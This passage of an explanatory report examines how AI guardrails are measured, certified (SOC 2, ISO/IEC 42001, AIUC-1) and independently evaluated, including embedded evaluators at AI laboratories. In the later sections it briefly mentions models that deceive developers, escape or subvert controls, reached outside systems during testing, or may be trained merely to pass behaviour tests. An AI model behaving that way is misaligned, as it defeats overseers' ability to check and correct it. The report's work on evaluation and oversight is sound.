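The detection rate is harder to measure because harmful messages are rare. Suppose an employee reads all 179 messages the guardrail blocked in the shop's invented month and finds that 80 were harmful. The employee also reads 1,000 of the 9,821 messages that got through and finds two more harmful ones. The guardrail could plausibly have missed anywhere from two to about 71 harmful messages in total, so its detection rate could be between 53% and 97%.

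The shop could instead write or buy a set of harmful prompts. If the guardrail catches 240 out of 300, the detection rate on prompts like these is probably between 75% and 85%. This estimate is much more precise, but how well it predicts detection of real attacks depends on how closely the prompts resemble them. Lakera provides free software that runs any detector on a buyer's own labelled prompts, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on Lakera's data or its ranking.

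The shop should keep its prompts private so that no vendor can train on them, and run them again after each update. It should also check that its contract allows the test, since terms of service kept commercial products out of Young's study.

Some buyers can't read their own traffic because a privacy policy or a contract forbids it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second AI model to estimate whether each of the guardrail's decisions was correct, so that no person has to read the messages. The second model takes each message and the guardrail's decision as input, and needs no access to the guardrail's internals. It is trained on public prompts with known labels.

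The researchers tried this on 13 datasets, holding out one at a time for testing. They used three downloadable guardrails in place of closed commercial ones. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, averaged 68% accuracy, well below its 85.3% in Young's study. The weakest guardrail was right 58% of the time, and the best second model correctly judged 84% of that guardrail's decisions. The improvement was smaller for the two better guardrails.

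The method is better at ranking decisions than at measuring accuracy. Even the best-calibrated version was overconfident or underconfident by about 20 percentage points on average, so a buyer cannot add up its estimates to get a reliable detection rate. But it gave lower scores to the more doubtful decisions. With the best versions, a buyer could accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions without review if it tolerated errors in 10% of those it accepted.

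All three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells guardrails, but they tested none of its products. They used public datasets and no real customer traffic. The strongest version relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may have been trained on some of those datasets, so these results could be inflated too.

The ranking could still save time for a shop that is allowed to read its messages. An employee who read the 500 most doubtful messages that got through would probably find more misses than one who read 500 at random. But the employee would also need to read a random sample to estimate the detection rate, because the doubtful messages would contain far more misses than ordinary traffic.

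## SOC 2 and AIUC-1: certificates from auditors the vendor pays

Few buyers have time to test the guardrails of every product they use, so most ask the vendor for an auditor's document instead. An AI vendor may offer a *SOC 2* report, in which an accountant assesses the company's internal controls, or an *ISO/IEC 42001* certificate, which covers how the company manages its AI work. Some now offer an *AIUC-1* certificate, which covers a particular AI agent. Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires someone to attack the product and record what happens. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor in all three cases.

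### What each document covers

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The *Journal of Accountancy* (2026), published by the American accountants' institute AICPA, explains that licensed accountants examine a service company's controls over its customers' data and report whether those controls are suitably designed and operate effectively. A control is a routine safeguard, such as cancelling an employee's password on the day they leave.

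Suppose the supplier of the furniture shop's chatbot requires two managers to approve any change to the guardrail's settings. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 changes from the past year and check each for both approvals. If all 25 have them, the control works as described. The guardrail could still miss half of all harmful messages, because the managers may have approved settings that let those messages through.

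Security is the only subject a SOC 2 report must cover, though a company can add up to four others. The closest to guardrail performance is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid and accurate. But the accountant judges this against objectives the company sets.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on one company's controls. The Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that it is not a certification. A careful reader needs to see what the auditor tested and which tests failed, but many buyers don't read that far. The report "has become a badge of trust", according to the same journal's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

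An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company runs its AI work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certifier. The auditor first reviews the documents and the management system's design, then checks whether the system works in practice. An auditor might confirm that a vendor sets a target for its guardrail's detection rate, measures the rate every month and acts when it falls short, but the vendor would still choose the target and do the measuring.

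AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An accountant would recognise many of them, such as rules on who approves changes. But AIUC also attacks the agent to test its safeguards, so AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that measures anything like guardrail performance.

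### An AIUC-1 certification from scoping to retest

KPMG (2026), one of the four largest accounting firms, announced in August that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it built.

Certification starts with scoping, in which the company and AIUC agree on which agent to assess. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest. (Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to audit against the standard.) Because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, the company has a lot of freedom to choose which product to submit and which tools and data to connect to it. KPMG submitted aIQ Capture, so the certificate does not cover KPMG's other AI tools.

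AIUC staff then compare the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard, and help the company fill any gaps. After that, they attack the agent, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful content or follow an attacker's instructions.

In the last step, the audit, an outside firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against AIUC-1, the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs. Sigman estimates that the whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks.

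Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that the company receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website. Fin sells a customer-service agent that holds the certificate, so it has a reason to praise the scheme, but it warns buyers that certification doesn't guarantee safety and advises them to ask for the report rather than settle for the badge. Only AIUC can issue the certificate, which is valid for 12 months as long as the technical tests take place at least every three months.

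The retests are an advantage over an annual audit, since AWS and other vendors update their guardrails automatically. But if a vendor changes the model behind an agent a week after a test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before anyone tests it again. Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What KPMG's 900 tests can show

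KPMG's announcement names the product and says it underwent more than 900 technical tests, covering hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. It doesn't give the number of failures, the version tested, the tools and data connected to the agent, or the auditor's name. A similar announcement by Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accountants, does name its auditor, Schellman.

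If aIQ Capture passed all 900 tests, and the tests were a fair sample of the attacks it will face, KPMG could be 95% confident that fewer than about one attack in 300 would succeed. If a quarter of the tests were prompt injections, the limit for prompt injections alone would be about one in 75. These results would be respectable for many uses, but KPMG has not published a pass rate. It may also have fixed some failures and retaken the same tests, in which case a perfect score would mainly show that the repairs worked, as with the Fortinet firewall that NSS Labs retested.

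Schellman says certification involves "thousands of adversarial scenarios", while KPMG gives a figure of 900. These are hard to reconcile unless the two firms are counting different things, which they may be, since one test can contain several prompts. A buyer with the full report could probably find out quickly.

Even the full report would have two further limits. Sigman and Fin each list the kinds of failure that AIUC tests for, and neither list includes wrongly refusing harmless requests, so the results may lack a false-alarm rate, as F5's published figures do. The tests also measure the agent as a whole, so a failed attack doesn't show that the guardrail blocked it. The model may have refused by itself, or the agent may have lacked the tool needed to do harm. This doesn't matter to a buyer of the whole agent, but a bank that wants to put the same guardrail around a different model would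 not know how much of the good result to credit to the guardrail.

### Who does what, and who depends on whom

The three documents divide the work differently.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with a consortium |
| Approves the auditors | State licensing boards, with peer review | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Chooses and pays the auditor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
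| Attacks the AI product | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |
| Issues the document | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC |
| Sells insurance on the product | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |

Like commercial testing laboratories, audit firms want repeat business, and strict firms may lose clients to lenient ones. Zeltser sees this danger in SOC 2 and expects it in AIUC-1 too.

An AIUC-1 auditor also depends on AIUC. Sensiba, for example, began with provisional accreditation from AIUC and became a fully accredited assessor in November 2026, according to Sensiba (2026). Auditors review evidence that includes AIUC's own test results. If the tests looked weak, the auditor would have to criticise the company that accredited it, which could presumably withdraw the accreditation.

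By Sigman's account, AIUC's staff help a company develop missing policies and technical safeguards, and AIUC then tests the result and issues the certificate. This creates another problem, because people often miss faults in their own advice. For that reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids certifiers to consult on the systems they certify. That rule doesn't apply to AIUC-1, which certifies agents. The help probably improves the product, but a separate consultant could provide it without also issuing the certificate.

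Some of the organisations that shape the standard also have an interest in it. KPMG announced its certificate and its plan to join the AIUC-1 Consortium in the same press release. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, contributes to the standard and lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. Google Cloud and Cisco, which both sell guardrails, are technical contributors.

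On the other hand, the consortium includes more than 250 security leaders from large companies, many of which presumably buy AI agents. Buyers have good reason to want demanding tests, so this is a better arrangement than the one behind the NSS Labs paper, which named no customer as a contributor. But AIUC-1's public descriptions don't show how much the buyers' views count when they disagree with AIUC's.

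### The rules on independence, and their gaps

Accountants have the oldest independence rules. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* calls independence a pillar of the AICPA's standards for this kind of work. For instance, an accounting firm may not own shares in a client or audit systems it manages for the client. The rules allow the client to pay the fee, which has always been normal in auditing.

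A newer risk comes from companies that sell software for preparing SOC 2 evidence. Sensiba explains that many of them refer customers to accounting firms, which then carry out the audits. Suppose a small firm gets 200 of its 250 SOC 2 clients through one software company. It could survive losing any single client over a critical report, but not losing the referrals that bring in 80% of its SOC 2 clients. That dependence might make it hard for the firm to be strict, even if it owns no shares in the software company or the clients it audits.

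The AICPA is aware of this. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* warns that an arrangement can threaten independence if it limits an accountant's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. It also tells accountants to look closely at contract terms that create financial dependency. The guidance is sensible but leaves the accountant to judge how much dependency is too much.

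Peer review, in which outsiders inspect some of an accounting firm's finished work, provides a check on that judgement. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned from 1 June 2026 to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and offer to help them choose which engagements to inspect. A firm that does badly may have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed engagements. By then, buyers may have relied on the reports for a year or more.

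ISO/IEC 42001 has a clearer separation of roles, because the national accreditation bodies that check certifiers do not sell the certificates. BSI, the British certifier, now lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC approves its own auditors. A buyer who sees BSI's name on an AIUC-1 report could easily but mistakenly assume that the three bodies had accredited BSI for that work too.

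ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. The rules cover impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing (iTeh, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*), and they supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 (EVS, *Auditing AI management systems*). BSI says one reason for the standard was that many of Britain's AI assurance providers also develop AI. BSI sells certification and convened the British experts who worked on the standard, so it benefits if buyers prefer certifiers that follow the standard. The standard should make it harder for a certifier to favour a client, but it doesn't require the certifier to measure a guardrail, and it doesn't cover AIUC-1.

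### What the insurer stands to lose

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders answer the charge that one company holds too many roles by arguing that AIUC sells insurance on the agents it certifies, so it will lose money if it certifies bad ones. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high. The comparison is fair about the fees, but it overlooks that the rating agencies, unlike an insurer, had not promised to cover investors' losses when a bond failed.

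The strength of this incentive depends on how large the certification fees are compared with the claims. Suppose AIUC charges $30,000 to certify an agent and $20,000 a year for a policy that pays $1 million if something goes badly wrong. Suppose also that a sound agent has a 1% chance of a claim each year and a weak one has a 3% chance. These figures are invented and exclude the cost of testing.

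| | Sound agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected claims | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Result on the insurance | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Certification fee | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Result overall | +$40,000 | +$20,000 |

AIUC would expect to lose money insuring the weak agent, but the certification fee would more than cover the loss. If the policy paid $10 million for the same premium, the expected loss would far exceed the fee, and AIUC would have a strong reason to refuse to certify the agent.

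An insurer can also deal with a weak agent by charging more. It could raise the premium from $20,000 to $40,000 and still issue the certificate if the agent met the minimum standard. The insurer would have judged the risk accurately and protected its own money, but buyers would see the same badge on this agent as on one with a third of the risk. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that with agent insurance "the premium becomes the audit". That would be true for buyers if they could see the premium and the exclusions. A scheme that published these, or graded its certificates, would give buyers much more of the insurer's information.

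The argument also works only for agents that AIUC insures. Certification makes a company eligible for insurance, but KPMG's announcement does not mention buying a policy for aIQ Capture. If a certified agent without a policy fails, AIUC loses only some reputation. AIUC may not bear the full loss even on the agents it insures. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes AIUC as reportedly not a licensed insurer. Companies that design policies often place most of the risk with a licensed insurer. If AIUC does this, that insurer would have a stronger reason than AIUC to demand accurate tests.

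Certification fees also arrive now, while large claims may take years. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Neely puts a more recent funding round at $40 million. Investors in a young company usually want fast growth, which for AIUC means issuing more certificates.

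The insurance still has some value as a safeguard. From each claim, AIUC would learn which certified agent failed and how, which is information no ordinary auditor has. It could use this to improve the standard, which it revises every quarter. Because many agents run on the same few models, one new attack could produce dozens of claims in a week, so an insurer has good reason to look for weaknesses that its customers share. This incentive is probably real but modest, and it would be easier to trust if AIUC published how many certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it covers and how many claims it has paid.

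### The accountants' joint offering with AIUC

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint product. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

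Combining the two makes sense because each covers something the other misses. For the furniture shop's supplier, the SOC 2 work could establish that nobody changes the guardrail's settings without approval, and AIUC's attacks could show how the agent behaves with those settings. Either result would be less useful alone; for example, a good test score soon loses its value if any employee can switch off the filter.

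Buyers may read the accountant's opinion as covering the attack results as well, so anyone who receives a combined report should check which firm takes responsibility for which conclusion. The AICPA writes the ethics rules for accountants who do this work, and it now has a commercial partner whose standard some of those accountants audit against. This gives it a little more to lose if AIUC-1 turns out badly, though it doesn't mean the AICPA will relax the rules. It may also have trouble persuading buyers that SOC 2 isn't a certification while selling it as half of an "assurance certification".

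Ten days after the joint announcement, Umesh (2026) reported in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA had opened a public consultation on possible changes to the criteria accountants use for SOC 2 reports. According to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), the stated aim is to make the reports more relevant, usable and valuable, and anyone can comment until 15 January 2027.

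Buyers of AI products could use the consultation to ask that any company listing a guardrail among its controls also state the detection rate and false-alarm rate it has measured, with the date and the test set. The accountant would check that the company had run the test and reported all of the results. Accountants are good at checking such records, and they would not need to become experts in prompt injection.

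### Delve and LiteLLM

In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, fabricated evidence for audits, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and used audit firms that approved reports without checking them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that the allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an older information security standard.

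Delve disputes the claims. It attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. A shared template could plausibly explain identical wording, and even identical typing errors, but it would be a poor explanation for identical test results at companies with different systems. Comparing the evidence behind the reports and asking the auditors what they looked at would settle the matter.

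If the allegations are true, most of the usual safeguards failed together. The independence rules work only if the auditor follows them. The profession knew of the danger, because the *Journal of Accountancy* had warned of "fast and easy" reports on 1 February, but the closer peer reviews were not due to start until June. Customers were unlikely to notice anything, because companies usually share SOC 2 reports privately. A buyer who reads one report can't tell that hundreds of other companies have almost the same one, so the comparison had to come from somebody with access to many reports.

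IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may bear the liability. If a shop chose its chatbot supplier based on a SOC 2 report and a customer's data leaked, the shop would still have to answer to the customer. Inc. reports that several of Delve's clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to other platforms.

AIUC-1 would resist this kind of fraud better in one respect, because AIUC runs the attacks itself and a software company in the middle could not simply invent the results. (Lovable is also on KPMG's list of companies with AIUC-1 certificates.) Policies and approval records would be easier to fake, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society. The scheme also relies heavily on AIUC, so careless testing there could affect every certificate, whereas a dishonest accounting firm can spoil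 only the reports it signs.

In 2026, attackers also compromised one of Delve's customers, LiteLLM, which makes software that routes requests between applications and AI models. LiteLLM's use of Delve does not show that its audit led to the attack. Attackers sometimes break into companies with excellent auditors, and a poor audit doesn't create the weakness that it overlooks. To establish a link, an investigator would have to find a control that LiteLLM's reports described as working, show that it was missing or broken, and show that the attackers exploited the gap.

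The compromise does show why a guardrail's buyer should care about the controls that SOC 2 covers. An attacker who takes over the software that routes a chatbot's messages may be able to read or change them before they reach the guardrail. The attacker may also be able to send messages around the guardrail, which then can't block them, however accurate it is.

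## Outside evaluators at AI laboratories: the conditions of independence

In the autumn of 2026, some AI laboratories began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, with access to unreleased models and the staff who build them. These evaluators mostly examine whether a model might deceive its developers or escape their controls, which are very different risks from those of the furniture shop's refund chatbot. But the evaluators had to negotiate who chooses them, what they may see and what they may publish, and a buyer of guardrails needs answers to the same questions.

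### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Three signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during testing.

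Anthropic acted on its pledge first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

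OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restricted than Altman promised. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access falls short of an employee's.

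| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | Each company hires its own auditor |
| What the evaluator may see | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each assessor | Left to the company and its auditor |
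| Who can redact or delay a report | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Left to the company and its auditor |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish it; Anthropic decides what to change | Assessors can publish within those limits; Transluce's full report also goes to a board committee | A board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem |

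None of these arrangements lets an outsider order a laboratory to fix a problem or hold back a model. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start".

The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and each company will write its own. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the guardrails that the furniture shop might use, are not among the six signatories.

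From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (the makers of the most advanced models) under SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. Unlike a voluntary pledge, the law does not let developers stop having audits when they become inconvenient. The quality of the audits will depend on the same conditions as in the voluntary arrangements.

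### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The choice of evaluator can distort a result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent evaluators would put a guardrail's detection rate at 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 86%, because they use different attacks and count borderline cases differently. A vendor that knows their methods can hire the one that will report 86%, eight points above the average. A rule against large fees would not prevent this. Somebody other than the vendor has to choose the evaluator. A regulator or a group of buyers could do so, or evaluators could be assigned at random, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

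The laboratories chose their own evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, so comparing the evaluators to bank supervisors overstates the evaluators' independence. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to exclude an expert it finds inconvenient. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected.

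Payment creates a different danger because an evaluator may soften its findings to keep a client. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids this by refusing compensation for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot.

An evaluator that works for free can still depend on the company it evaluates, because it needs access to do its job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The article also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step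 aside.

This is a serious objection, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A timid evaluator would probably have left that out. Still, this is only one disagreement, and the two sides shared the main conclusion, so it doesn't show what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous to release.

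Donors may support a few non-profits that study a few laboratories without charging them, but they are unlikely to pay for tests of every guardrail on the market, so most guardrail evaluators will need to charge fees. A fee does less harm to their independence if it is fixed in advance, doesn't depend on the result, and comes from a fund that many vendors pay into.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A conflict can also arise when the company tries to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but most auditors would find it awkward to assess a company that had recently tried to buy them.

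### Keeping the evaluator out of the design

An evaluator should not judge a control it helped to build. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this point about the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments but doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, as the article discloses. But the accord does leave these terms open, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

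Goodfire's work for OpenAI shows how easily the roles of evaluator and contractor can mix. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The help may be valuable, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. But if OpenAI adopts a fix that Goodfire proposed, someone other than Goodfire should test whether it works. AIUC has a similar problem when it helps companies fill gaps and then certifies their agents.

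Apollo Research's independence is harder to judge. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stress-testing a method is different from designing it, and the experience makes an evaluator more useful. A conflict of interest would arise if Apollo recommended a change and then became the only outsider to assess it. A rule could let evaluators report a weakness in full but require a different team to approve the fix.

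### What the evaluator may examine

An evaluator with too little access may test the wrong thing. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk can also lie in a company's procedures, for example if its monitors don't cover every internal use of a model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it gains if laboratories accept the argument, but an outsider who sees only the final version clearly can't check how staff use earlier ones.

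Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write before answering, along with a large number of records from earlier training and tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This rule is easy to follow, and it helps readers judge a report even when a company has good reasons to refuse a request.

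Good access is of limited use if the evaluation's scope is too narrow. A buyer who sees a favourable report may take it as an endorsement of the whole product when the evaluator examined only one part. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to make much difference to employers' behaviour. An audit requirement like this can do harm if it reassures people about risks nobody examined.

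Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the training run and METR decides what to look for within it. This is better than a fixed list of questions from the company, but METR cannot choose to examine a different run that worries it more. The equivalent for a guardrail would be for the vendor to choose the product and the setting while the tester chose the attacks. The tester could find weaknesses the vendor had not expected, but only at a setting the buyer might never use.

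### What the public may read

A company that controls publication can hide a bad result, as vendors can with some commissioned tests. The laboratories' agreements with outside evaluators mostly forbid this but allow redactions, and METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much redactions can remove.

Between August and October 2026, before Anthropic announced the six-person team, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR reviewed internal performance data, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other laboratories' models.

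Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. But the strongest evidence that AI speeds up research may also be the most useful to a competitor, so the redactions could make the effect look weaker in the public report than it is. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this, and METR could share its main conclusions freely.

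METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning, but they know where they have to take its word. Without the list, they could not tell whether evidence had been withheld or had never existed. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

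OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule will be hard to enforce, since most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model also contain confidential information. The clearest restriction is on Transluce, which cannot publish any result about an internal-only model. If its most worrying evidence came from such a model, the public would not see it, but OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee would, because Transluce will send the committee its unredacted findings. This protects against a manager who wants to hide a problem, but the committee could still decide to accept it.

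Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or speak loosely. It also means staff need to know what they may tell an evaluator, and a dispute at OpenAI in October shows what can happen if they don't.

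On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

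Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and a company must be able to protect secrets even from well-meaning staff. But employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute like this may become less willing to talk to evaluators, whoever was at fault. A written list of permitted topics, agreed between the company and the evaluator, would protect both sides. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for answering questions about those topics.

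### Competence, retests and a check on the evaluator

An independent evaluator can still be wrong, as NSS Labs admitted in its settlement with CrowdStrike. Desai points out that AI assessments need two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while auditors have more experience checking controls and evidence. A team without auditors could attack a guardrail expertly and still not notice that the vendor had supplied a different version from the one customers use.

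Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to pass those tests. The word "auditing" suggests more precision than the field has yet. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can challenge the evaluator's judgement. This is a strong argument against heavy redaction, because readers have less reason to rely on an expert's unexplained conclusion when experts have no agreed method.

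Guardrails are easier to assess in this respect, since a tester can count how many harmful messages a filter catches. Even so, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what assessors intend. Published results for Amazon's guardrail differ widely, which supports this warning.

There may also be too few competent assessors. In its roadmap, the British government values the country's AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and expects it to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which implies growth of about 30% a year. DSIT sees a particular role for third-party firms in serving companies without in-house skills, but those companies are also the least able to recognise a bad assessor.

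Even a competent assessment goes out of date. If a vendor updates its guardrail every month, an annual audit tests about one version in 12. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies at regular intervals to avoid depending on individual releases. A guardrail vendor could also rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and send the results to the evaluator, who would investigate any large change in them. The evaluator should also keep some tests secret.

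Finally, someone has to check the evaluator. Desai argues that AI assessors should face independent quality review, as accountants do through peer review and certifiers do through accreditation. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will make it easier to compare evaluators, but the evaluator is still reporting on itself. A second team could provide a stronger check by repeating a random 5% of the tests and publishing any differences. The evaluator wouldn't know in advance which tests would be repeated, so it would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

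### Licensed verifiers

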